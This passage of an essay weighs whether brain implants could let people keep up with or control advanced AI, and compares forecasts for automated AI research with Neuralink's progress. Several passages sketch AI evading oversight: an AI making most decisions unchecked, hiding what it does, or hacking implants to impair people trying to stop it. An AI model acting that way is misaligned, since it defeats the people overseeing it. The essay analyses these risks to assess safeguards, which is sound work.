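| Thinking faster | Speed up the person's own reasoning | Time people on unfamiliar problems with no AI helping them |
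| Gaining abilities from attached AI | Let the person do things that only AI could do before | Compare the person with someone using the same AI on a screen |
| Keeping interests joined | Keep the AI working for the person even when it could gain by not doing so | See whether the AI obeys a refusal that costs it something |

In Silicon Valley, "the Merge" means the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one, as Vance explains in *The Merge*. The evidence for each of the four benefits is very different, but people who look forward to the Merge often seem to expect all four together.

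### Exchanging information faster

Musk's case for Neuralink starts from how slowly people communicate. In an interview reported by Fortune (2024), he said AI would get "bored" waiting for people who communicate at a few bits per second. In the same interview, published as Fridman's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he hoped for 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years. At about 6.5 bits per word, a million bits per second is about 150,000 words per second, and 150,000 words is the length of a long novel.

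Musk also estimated, in a remark quoted by Muskwiki's *Human–AI symbiosis*, that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a whole day. He is roughly right, since someone who speaks 16,000 words in a day conveys about 100,000 bits, or 1.2 per second. But the average is low mainly because people spend most of the day not talking. Speaking 16,000 words takes less than two hours at an ordinary pace. An implant ten times as fast would cut that to 11 minutes, but the daily average would stay the same unless the person had more to say.

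An implant that sends information into the brain has to compete with a screen. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that screens already send information from the internet into people's brains. The visual cortex is good at absorbing words. To beat reading, an implant would have to fit new knowledge into the beliefs and skills a person already has, not just deliver data. Bostrom made much the same objection in *Superintelligence* in 2014. He thought the slow step was making sense of information, and that people could get most of an implant's benefits from a device outside the body.

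mdserruya, in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, adds a comparison with bonobos, whose senses and muscles carry information about as fast as ours. Since bonobos don't do science, the difference must lie in what happens between input and output. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a faster connection would by itself make people cleverer, though Musk could answer that he only wants people to be able to work with AI more closely.

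Known neuroscience permits an implant that carries information as fast as speech, and perhaps a few times faster. Vinge suggested in 1993 that a link through the optic nerve might reach the much higher rate of a million bits per second, but only if engineers understood the fine structure of vision and placed a huge web of electrodes with extreme precision. Adding such a link in addition to the existing senses would be much harder. He wondered whether the brain would have to grow around the device from the start, and proposed experiments on animal embryos.

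A modestly faster connection between brain and computer would do little to prevent harm. Suppose an AI agent leaves a million words of records a day. Reading them takes 69 hours at a normal speed and 23 hours at three times that speed, so even at the faster speed, one person would have to read almost nonstop to follow one agent. A company with a thousand agents needs a way to pick out the few hundred words that matter, and software can do that and show them on a screen. A faster connection would also do little to help people give orders to an AI, because the most important orders are short. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff could have stopped the hacking test in a few words, but they decided to let it continue.

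### Thinking faster

Deutsch argued that people could match AI because computation is universal, so minds differ only in knowledge, speed and memory. Harris objected that people facing a superintelligence would be like a chicken facing quantum physics. Deutsch replied that the chicken lacks memory and knowledge, and guessed that even a chimpanzee's brain could hold the knowledge needed to learn language, if surgeons could somehow put it there. People already have that knowledge, and could add memory if they needed more.

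This may not be enough for understanding. Someone with a pencil and a list of instructions could work through every step of a chess program without learning why its moves are good. Deutsch would say that a person can also look for the explanation, and that no explanation is permanently out of reach.

Even if he is right, two universal computers can take very different amounts of time to do the same computation. A language model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, does roughly 200 billion sums to produce one piece of a word. A person could do the same sums by hand, but at one a second, without sleeping, they would take about 6,300 years, which is far too slow to compete with the computer.

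If the universality claim is right, people can understand anything an AI can, but not as quickly. Deutsch expects better hardware to supply the speed. But an implant that runs a fast processor beside the brain leaves the neurons working at their own pace. Most neurons can fire at most a few hundred times a second, and even a simple thought depends on signals passing through many of them in turn. To make someone reason ten times faster, a device would have to speed up or replace a large share of those neurons, not just record from a few thousand. Warming neurons by 10°C might double the pace of many of their processes, but a 5°C rise in body temperature can kill.

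Musk predicted in 2024 that within a year or two someone with a Neuralink implant would outperform a professional video game player, because the person would react faster. That is plausible, because a typical reaction takes about 200 milliseconds and bypassing the hand might save several tens of them. But nobody knows how to speed up the rest of the reaction, in which the player sees the target and chooses what to do.

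If someone did find a way to speed up thinking, it would help people understand an emergency and decide what to do, but they would still have to wait for everything else. Speed alone might also not be enough. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight even after the equivalent of a thousand years of a dog's life. He suspected that a strong superintelligence would differ from us by more than speed. Deutsch would answer that people, unlike dogs, can create any explanation. The disagreement is hard to settle, but it matters less for implants than it may seem, because even if Deutsch is right, implants would need to provide a speed-up that known neuroscience doesn't offer.

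### Gaining abilities from attached AI

An implant could instead leave the brain as it is and connect it to a machine that does the difficult thinking. This is the oldest of the four hopes. In 1993, Vinge argued that amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier way to reach superhuman ability than building AI from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing human intelligence. He didn't think this had to begin with surgery. He believed that someone with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence.

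The inventor Ray Kurzweil goes much further. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he forecasts that microscopic machines will link the brain's outer layers to remote computers, and that people will eventually become millions of times more intelligent. In his view, humans and AI would not compete, because the AI would be part of us.

In a 2023 essay labelled as speculative, the machine-learning writer Beren gave a technical reason to think this could work. Brains and large neural networks learn from similar data and may represent the world in similar ways. If so, a fairly simple formula could translate between them, and people could download skills or share memories. The main obstacle would be reading and writing enough signals. There is some evidence for the similarity, since researchers have used simple formulas to predict part of a listener's brain activity from a language model's internal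 states. But predicting activity is far easier than changing the connections that store a skill. Yudkowsky and Soares think scientists are a long way from decoding the "data format" of thought. They also worry that partial decoding would help AI researchers before it helped anyone who wanted an implant.

Their main argument is a comparison with horses. Someone could in principle build a mechanically enhanced horse that keeps up with the fastest racing car. But nobody could have built one in 1908 that kept up with the Model T, even by starting two to twenty years before the car went on sale, because improving a horse is much harder than building a car. The analogy is a fair warning that AI may arrive before enhanced brains, and a good reply to anyone who hopes to speed up the brain itself. It is weaker against attached AI, because people who could ride in a car didn't need a faster horse.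 Someone with attached AI could likewise keep up with it, but might not control it.

In chess, a person and a machine together could for a time beat either alone, as Deutsch would predict, but this didn't last. Vinge suggested letting such teams enter tournaments. Garry Kasparov played the first well-known match of this kind in 1998, and in 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament in which grandmasters also had computers, because the amateurs were better at managing the programs. Since then the programs have improved so much that a person who overrules one usually makes the team worse.

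While such a period lasts, it is hard to see what an implant would add. The amateurs used keyboards, and a person can consult the same AI on a laptop, which is much easier to replace than an implant. According to Vance, Noland Arbaugh knew when he got Neuralink's first implant that it would be the worst one the company ever made.

People also first need to know how to make a capable AI reliable, and an implant doesn't solve that problem. An AI that is as capable as the dangerous one and reliably on their side can protect them without an implant, while putting an unreliable AI in closer contact with their brains makes matters worse.

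### Keeping human and AI interests joined

Some people want to merge with AI so that there will be no opposing side. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman called merging "probably our best-case scenario". He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to dominate and only one can, so it is better to have one team whose members all care about each other. He thought the process had already started with phones and search engines, and that it could range from electrodes in the brain to a very close friendship with a chatbot.

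Altman has since acted on the idea as a co-founder of Merge Labs, which launched in January 2026 with $252 million from investors including OpenAI, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). The company wants to connect with neurons using molecules and ultrasound, without placing anything in brain tissue. If that works, healthy people would have far less reason to refuse. Merge Labs says it is thinking in "decades rather than years".

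Altman's argument has a gap, because connecting an AI to a person wouldn't by itself make it want the same things. The rabies virus is about as closely connected to a dog's brain as anything could be, and it spreads by making the dog bite. People belong to one species and still fight wars. An AI might care about the person it is attached to because of how its developers trained it, but then the training would be the reason it cared, and the same training could work for an AI in a data centre. The connection might help a little if the AI needed something from the person that it couldn't get elsewhere, but a superintelligence would presumably find substitutes for most things a human brain can do.

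Merging would also have to include nearly every powerful AI. Ten million people could each have a loyal AI in their heads and still be in danger from a hostile AI that belonged to nobody. They might defend themselves better than unaided people could, but only if their AIs were about as capable as the hostile one. Beren accepts this and argues that people can stay in control only if they keep a "monopoly on agency", meaning that AI systems don't pursue goals of their own. He expects this to be a constant struggle, because it is easy to turn a capable model into an independent agent.

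### Who makes the decisions

A partnership protects people only if the human can still reject the AI's actions. Suppose an AI takes a tenth of a second per action, and its human partner takes two seconds to approve each one. Together they act once every 2.1 seconds, 21 times slower than the AI alone. An implant that halves the approval time still leaves them 11 times slower. If the person checks only one action in a thousand, the pair loses just 2% of its speed, but the AI makes 99.9% of the decisions alone. Competition would push people towards such occasional checks, because rivals who check less get more done.

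People can sometimes stay in charge of an AI that makes far more decisions than they can review. A government minister can run a department while making perhaps a dozen of the thousands of decisions it handles each day. People can likewise set goals and limits for an AI beforehand and look closely at the few decisions that matter most, and they don't need an implant to do either. This works only as long as those in charge get honest reports and can tell when something is wrong. It would fail with an AI that hides what it is doing or whose plans nobody understands.

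An implant might even make it harder to say no. Signals from the brain are noisy, so software has to guess what the user means. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that fast brain-computer interfaces will benefit from AI that can "interpret intent" from limited signals. Imagine software that has learned to expect its user to approve the AI's plans 95% of the time, with an implant that reads a yes or a no correctly 80% of the time. The user means no, and the implant reads no. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the user really meant no is

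(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 17%

So software that chooses the likeliest meaning will record a yes whatever the implant reads, and the user can't refuse. Fixing this would require an implant that is right more than 95% of the time, or software that ignores its prior estimate of the user's answer whenever it requests permission. Clicking a button marked "no" doesn't have this problem.

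### Risks that implants would create

Any networked device can have flaws that let intruders in. In 2017, US regulators announced a software fix for about 465,000 pacemakers because someone nearby could have changed their settings, although they knew of no patient harmed this way. An intruder in a speech implant could learn what its user was trying to say. An implant that also writes to the brain would be more dangerous. Electrodes that treat Parkinson's disease have occasionally made patients manic or impulsive, so stimulation can affect judgement, even though nobody can use it to plant a chosen belief. A hostile superintelligence that broke into such devices could directly impair the people trying to stop it. An accidental fault could also be serious, as it was when the CrowdStrike update crashed computers.

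A company could manipulate people through an implant without hacking it. Altman wrote that he found it very hard to resist the algorithms on his phone, and that he had become extremely addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to stop. He offered this as evidence that the merge had begun. It is also evidence against merging, because an implant would give a company that profits from holding people's attention much better information about them, and they couldn't leave the implant in another room.

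Unequal access worries even some supporters. One of Vinge's reviewers pointed out that amplifying the intelligence of individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge took this seriously and thought a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced human, because evolution has given people a deadly attitude to competition. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk instead describes Neuralink's long-term aim as a symbiosis with AI that would bring "a sort of democratization of intelligence". Whether implants spread intelligence or concentrated it would depend on prices, laws and who controls the software. If the first powerful implants went to a few thousand rich people or soldiers, everyone else would have to keep up with them as well as with the AI.

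None of these risks is unique to implants. Merge Labs names safety, privacy, accessibility and effects on society as problems to deal with, according to Pulse 2.0's *Merge Labs*. The risks still raise the standard an implant has to meet, because a device that makes its users slightly quicker but leaves them open to attack would make people less safe overall.

### Helping without keeping up

Enhanced people might be useful without matching a superintelligence, because they could work out how to make one safe before anyone builds it. Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to pursue enhancement for this reason, even though they consider it hopeless to keep pace with AI. They don't regard enhancement as a substitute for stopping AI development, because the enhanced researchers would need time to do their work.

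This claim is much easier to defend, because the enhanced people don't have to react in minutes and a few hundred of them might be enough. They need better judgement and originality, but there is little evidence so far that implants improve either. The closest result is from a 2018 memory study. Hampson and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus, a brain area involved in forming memories, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there. The stimulation copied patterns from each patient's own brain activity, and scores on memory tests improved by about 35%. That might help a patient with memory loss a great deal, but it would probably help a safety researcher less, since the researcher can already look things up.

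Genetic enhancement aims more directly at general intelligence. Parents using IVF could choose among embryos according to genes associated with it. Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that picking the best of ten embryos might add about 11 or 12 IQ points, if scientists learned to predict intelligence well from genes. Predictions using the data available in 2019 implied a gain of only two or three points. The method avoids brain surgery and could produce unusually able researchers over several generations, but each generation takes more than twenty years to grow up.

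Brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. Deutsch's universality claim is much more useful here. If a mind is a program, it can run on faster hardware, and an emulated person on a computer ten times as fast would think ten times as fast, which no implant offers. But the biological original would gain nothing directly, and the copy would raise many of the same worries as an AI, since someone could duplicate it, alter it or run it faster than anyone could supervise. Emulation is also a distant prospect. Scientists have mapped the connections of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but a human brain has about 86 billion, and a map alone doesn't show how each connection behaves. Bostrom warned that engineers might first learn from emulation research how to build AI inspired by the brain.

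### The minimum useful implant

An implant is a safeguard only if people who have it can prevent harm that the same people, with the same AI helping them, would fail to prevent using screens and keyboards. To do that, it would have to meet at least these conditions:

1. It halves the total response time in the emergencies it is meant for.
2. Its user can refuse an AI's action, and neither the AI nor the software reading the signals can override or fake the refusal.
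3. If it fails or someone breaks into it, the AI loses permission to act, and the user's judgement is unaffected.
4. The people with the power to stop a dangerous AI have the implant before that AI exists.

The factor of two is a judgement, but a smaller gain would soon disappear. Halving the response time doubles the pace of AI progress that people can cope with. In Chan and colleagues' scenario of a tenfold speed-up over 17 months, the pace of progress first doubles after about nine months, so even this implant would give people only about nine months more. It can halve the response time only in emergencies where reading, thinking and giving orders take up more than half of that time. If the implant made people three times as fast at those tasks, the tasks would have to take up three quarters of the response time.

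Researchers could test the first two conditions in an exercise. They would give two groups of inspectors the same AI tools, one group with implants and the other with screens, and hide some dangerous actions among thousands of harmless ones. The implant group would have to catch at least as many dangerous actions as the screen group and stop them in half the time, while another team tried to forge the implant group's approvals.

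To be a safeguard, an implant would at minimum have to help its user understand a situation much faster than a screen can, without giving anyone else a way to change the user's mind. A device that only reads from the brain would probably fail the first condition, because giving orders is rarely the slow part. Meeting that condition almost certainly means sending information into the brain. The implant wouldn't have to make anyone think a million times faster, and a few hundred users at AI companies and government agencies might be enough to begin with.

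## Forecasting which technology would arrive first

An implant can't help people control an AI that arrived years before it. To compare the two arrival dates, we need a milestone for each technology. For AI, a sensible milestone is a system that can do its own research without people, because progress may speed up sharply after that. For implants, the milestone is when the few hundred people who could stop a dangerous AI have the minimum useful implant, which halves response time and leaves its user able to refuse.

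Noland Arbaugh became Neuralink's first trial participant in January 2024, but that didn't bring the implant milestone much closer. His implant only reads from his brain, it lets him do what other people do with a mouse, and he isn't in charge of any AI. Forecasters often mistake a demonstration for deployment, and people do this with AI too. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop. AI can therefore complete the whole process at least once, but no company could dismiss its researchers on that basis.

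### Forecasts for AI that does its own research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, gives some of the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down much. By their definition, it arrives roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

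They changed their minds mainly because of METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might hold progress back. Outsiders therefore can't check the part that matters most for whether the acceleration will last.

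The group's forecasts have moved a lot. In January 2026 it expected superintelligence in 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program.

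Small changes in the inputs can move such dates by years. In a simple model that the AI Futures Project published in August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled programmers' productivity, and that the gain above normal productivity was doubling every five months. He set the threshold for the Automated Coder at 20 times normal productivity, so the gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. If the gain doubled every ten months instead, the date would be early 2030.

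The energy writer and technologist Ramez Naam thinks the early dates are wrong. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the early forecasts imply. His argument uses little or no data from Anthropic, so he and METR could both be right about different companies. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that these abilities are also becoming more difficult to measure, which makes the dispute harder to settle.

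Other forecasters use different milestones. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though Altman has said the company may completely fail to meet this goal. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts about AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100. Metaculus asks about a "weakly general" AI and about a stricter version, whose requirements include passing a two-hour Turing test and assembling a model car.

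| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers preferable to the best human ones | Probably 2027 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | AI completes research projects that take people months | Mid-2028, on tentative extrapolations |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
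| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, stricter version | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Better than most professionals at all non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

An AI could take over AI research without being able to assemble a model car or do every office job, so the dates in the last two rows should be later than the date of the milestone used here. Those forecasts also predate METR's investigation, and the forecasters might now give earlier dates. But METR compared Anthropic's earlier progress with only about a year of faster progress, and extrapolating from one good year is another common mistake.

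### The gap between automated research and superintelligence

Implant developers would have more time if superintelligence came long after automated research, but Lifland and colleagues don't expect a long gap. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, which could be only months after research is automated. In August, Halstead had allowed for a longer gap between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work, but he thought a gap of more than five years was quite unlikely once AI also speeds up chip production.

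*Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Its author, Zvi, worries that some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also reports that Christiano, who had long defended gradual takeoff, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Hardly any of these forecasters expect there to be another decade to develop brain implants before superintelligence arrives.

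### How fast brain recording improves

Implants have a growth trend of their own. Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years for five decades. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, whose data go back to about 1950, still quotes that figure, as does Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*. But progress may have sped up. xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) found a shorter doubling time, and when Stevenson redid the analysis, he got 4.5 to 5.6 years.

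Going from a thousand neurons to a million takes ten doublings. These would take 70 years at the older rate and 45 at the fastest rate Stevenson found. Nobody knows whether a useful implant needs a million neurons, so these aren't forecasts of when one will arrive. The trend also covers only reading from the brain, but the minimum useful implant almost certainly has to write to it.

Brain implants for people improve less smoothly than the records set in laboratories. The Utah array, a chip with about 100 rigid spikes, was the leading research implant for most of two decades and changed very little. Neuralink then built an implant with more than 1,000 electrodes within a few years of its founding in 2016. Another jump like that is possible, but the new device would then have to pass clinical trials.

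### From a first trial to healthy users

In the United States, a company usually first runs a small trial to test whether a new implant is safe and workable, then a pivotal trial to provide the main evidence for approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a device for particular patients, and a company that wants to sell it to healthy people needs evidence that the benefit to them justifies brain surgery.

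| Stage | Neuralink's progress |
|---|---|
| Permission for a first human trial | Refused in 2022, granted in May 2023 |
| First person implanted | January 2024 |
| Permission for a pivotal trial | November 2026, for people with ALS |
| Approval for patients | The company hopes for 2029 |
| Approval for healthy people | No announced date |

Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports approval of a trial, not of the implant itself. As of 30 October, no health authority had approved a Neuralink device, according to Tesla Mag. An automated news summary, AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026), says researchers will follow participants for 24 months. If that is right and the last participant has surgery at the end of 2027, follow-up will end in late 2029. The FDA would still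 have to review the results, so approval in 2029 would probably require it to accept some results before follow-up ends.

Even then, the approved device would read movement signals for people with ALS. An implant that writes useful information into a healthy brain would be a new device, and its makers would have to start again near the top of the table.

### What Neuralink planned and what it did

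Musk has treated this as a race from early on. In September 2022 he told Neuralink's staff, "We need to get there before the AI takes over." The journalist Ashlee Vance was in the room, and Vance's Bloomberg article, *Elon Musk's Brain Implant Startup Is Ready to Start Surgery* (2023), is also the original source of widely repeated figures for how many people the company planned to implant. *The costs behind Elon Musk's Neuralink clinical trials*, in Becker's Spine Review, takes its figures from that article, for instance. Vance took them from documents that Neuralink gave its investors, so they come from a company trying to raise money.

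The actual numbers for 2024 and 2025 come from ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, which lists known users. The 2026 figure is the "30+ participants" Neuralink announced in November minus the 2024 and 2025 numbers.

| Year | Planned surgeries | Actual surgeries |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 11 | 3 |
| 2025 | 27 | 16 |
| 2026 | 79 | Roughly 10 or more by 25 November |
| 2027 | 499 | |
| 2030 | 22,204 | |

The plan called for 117 people in total by the end of 2026, and Neuralink has reached about a quarter of that. Its other forecasts were also too optimistic. In 2019 the company said human trials could begin in 2020. *Musk's Neuralink plans to embed coin-sized computer brain implants into human patients* (Vance, 2022) reported a new target of six months, but the first surgery came almost fourteen months after that report. According to Fortune's *Musk says Neuralink implanted third patient with brain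 device* (2025), Musk planned 20 to 30 more implants in 2025, but the company completed 16 that year.

Those 16 were still more than five times as many as in 2024. Someone who extrapolated from that one year's growth would have expected about 85 surgeries in 2026. Musk encouraged such hopes. Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says* (2026) reports that he promised "high-volume production" and almost fully automated surgery for 2026. The Debrief's *Neuralink Set to Launch 'High-Volume' Brain Implant Production as Competitors Weigh In* (2026) reports that Carolina Aguilar, who runs the rival company INBRAIN, took this to mean hundreds of implants a year, moving towards the low thousands.

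In 2025 Neuralink told investors it now planned to perform 2,000 surgeries a year by 2029 and 20,000 a year by 2031, according to Reuters. At the time it had publicly mentioned nine implants, according to Quartz. To get from about a dozen surgeries in 2026 to 2,000 in 2029, it would have to increase its annual total more than fivefold a year on average.

Sales of brain implants might rise quickly after approval. Early trials are small by design, so the number of participants is a poor guide to how many implants a factory could make. But a serious fault could stop sales. Florian Solzbacher, a co-founder of the implant company Blackrock Neurotech, recalls that the FDA once halted a large company's pacemaker sales over problems with the wires.

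A few hundred users might be enough for a safeguard, so production is probably not what prevents Neuralink from providing one. Under the 2023 plan, more than 600 people would have had devices by the end of 2027, but only for moving cursors or producing speech.

### Progress since Harris and Deutsch spoke

Harris and Deutsch spoke in 2015, and both technologies have come a long way since.

| | Around 2015 | December 2026 |
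|---|---|---|
| AI and language | No program could reliably write a coherent page | AI writes most of the code at the companies that build it |
| AI and research | People did practically all of it | AI completes tasks that take experts hours to days |
| Cursor control by implant | About 4 bits per second | 11.3 bits per second (the record) |
| Speech by implant | No paralysed person had produced sentences this way | 56 words per minute at home |

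The best cursor speed has doubled about every seven years, which happens to match the older trend in the number of neurons recorded. The length of task that AI can complete doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, it would double 13 times in seven years, a more than 8,000-fold increase.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to implants. A person has no use for a cursor 8,000 times as fast, while AI that can do longer tasks is more useful to almost everyone. Restoring speech to someone who had lost it is also a bigger achievement than its words per minute suggest. But Deutsch expected the same technology to speed up both people and machines. In the eleven years since, AI has gone from barely able to write to doing much of its makers' programming, while implants have brought some paralysed people closer to the abilities that others already had.

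### An illustrative forecast

After eight years of reporting on Neuralink, Vance writes that he can't claim to know how fast either AI or brain implants will progress. A rough calculation can still show which assumptions matter. For each year, the calculation multiplies the chance that the useful implant arrives that year by the chance that AI has not reached its milestone by the end of that year. The sum of these results is the chance that the implant comes first.

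Suppose the implant is equally likely to arrive in any of the twenty years from 2036 to 2055, so each year gets 5%. This is generous, because it assumes that the implant does arrive. For AI, try three sets of dates:

- The early dates give AI a 50% chance by the end of 2027, close to Lifland's view. The chance that it still hasn't arrived then halves every three years.
- The middle dates use Halstead's August forecast for the Automated Coder, which was 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The remaining chance halves in those five years, and the calculation lets it keep halving at that rate.
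- The late dates give AI a 2% chance each year that it arrives, if it hasn't already. This roughly reproduces the Forecasting Research Institute's figures.

With the middle dates, there is a 15% chance that AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2036, so that year contributes 5% × 15%, or about 0.8%. The contribution falls to 0.2% by 2045, and the total over all twenty years is about 5%. The last column repeats the calculation for an implant that arrives between 2032 and 2041, with a 10% chance in each year.

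| AI dates | Implant first, if it arrives in 2036–2055 | Implant first, if it arrives in 2032–2041 |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 1% | 7% |
| Middle | 5% | 15% |
| Late | 68% | 81% |

The chance that implants arrive first depends mostly on the AI dates. Switching from the early to the late AI dates raises it from 1% to 68%, while moving the implant nine years earlier adds at most 13 percentage points. Someone who gave the early and middle AI dates a weight of 40% each and the late dates 20% would put the chance at about 16% for the later implant, and more than four fifths of that would come from the late AI dates.

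The milestones don't match perfectly. The Automated Coder would probably arrive somewhat before AI that can do all of its own research, and the Forecasting Research Institute's AI somewhat after it. The implant's chances improve a little if it only has to arrive before superintelligence. With the middle dates and the later implant, a one-year gap between automated research and superintelligence raises the chance from 5% to 6%, and a five-year gap raises it to 11%.

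A more serious weakness is that the calculation treats the two dates as independent. Suppose research in general is equally likely to turn out easy or hard. If it is easy, AI arrives in 2030 and the implant in 2038. If it is hard, AI arrives in 2045 and the implant in 2053. The implant comes second in both cases, but a calculation that assumes independence would also count the case where AI arrives in 2045 and the implant in 2038, and would give the implant a 25% chance of arriving first. Anything that delays both technologies, such as a war or a shortage of money, makes the table too optimistic about implants in the same way.

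### Whether AI would speed up implants

The dates could also depend on each other because AI helps design implants. Deutsch could fairly say that this is what he meant by people and machines sharing a technology. How much AI helps depends on how much of the work of developing implants is design.

A hypothetical implant project would normally take 12 years, with 4 for design and 8 for trials and rollout. If AI made design ten times faster, the project would still take 8.4 years, and even instant design would only cut it to 8. With the tenfold speedup, a project started at the end of 2027 would have the implant ready in the spring of 2036. In Chan and colleagues' scenario, AI progress would have reached ten times today's pace long before then.

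The example somewhat understates AI's advantage, because it assumes that the engineers' first design works. If that design failed at the end of its trials and they had to start again, they would need 24 years. An AI that got the design right the first time would cut that to 8.4 years.

The other eight years could shrink too. The FDA originally wanted Neuralink to wait at least a year after its first human surgery before implanting more people, but it dropped that condition, and the second participant had surgery about six months after the first. Finding volunteers shouldn't take long, since more than 10,000 people are reportedly on Neuralink's waiting list. Researchers could test several designs at once, and a device for a few hundred officials wouldn't need a national network of clinics. If all this cut the eight years to four, the whole project would take 4.4 years.

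Implant trials would be hard to shorten much, because learning whether an implant still works safely after two years takes two years, however clever its designer. A government could accept less evidence in an emergency, but the people in charge of stopping a dangerous AI would then have implants that might impair their judgement.

Deliberately slowing AI down would give implants more time without rushing their trials. The AI Futures forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so any slowdown would make their dates later. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, in December Amodei published a second essay on pacing AI, which lists five things he wants legislation to include. With the middle AI dates and the later implant, a five-year delay to AI would raise the implant's chance of coming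 first from 5% to 11%. The European Union took less than five years to pass its AI Act and bring it into force, so governments could also use the delay to put in place safeguards that don't depend on brain surgery.
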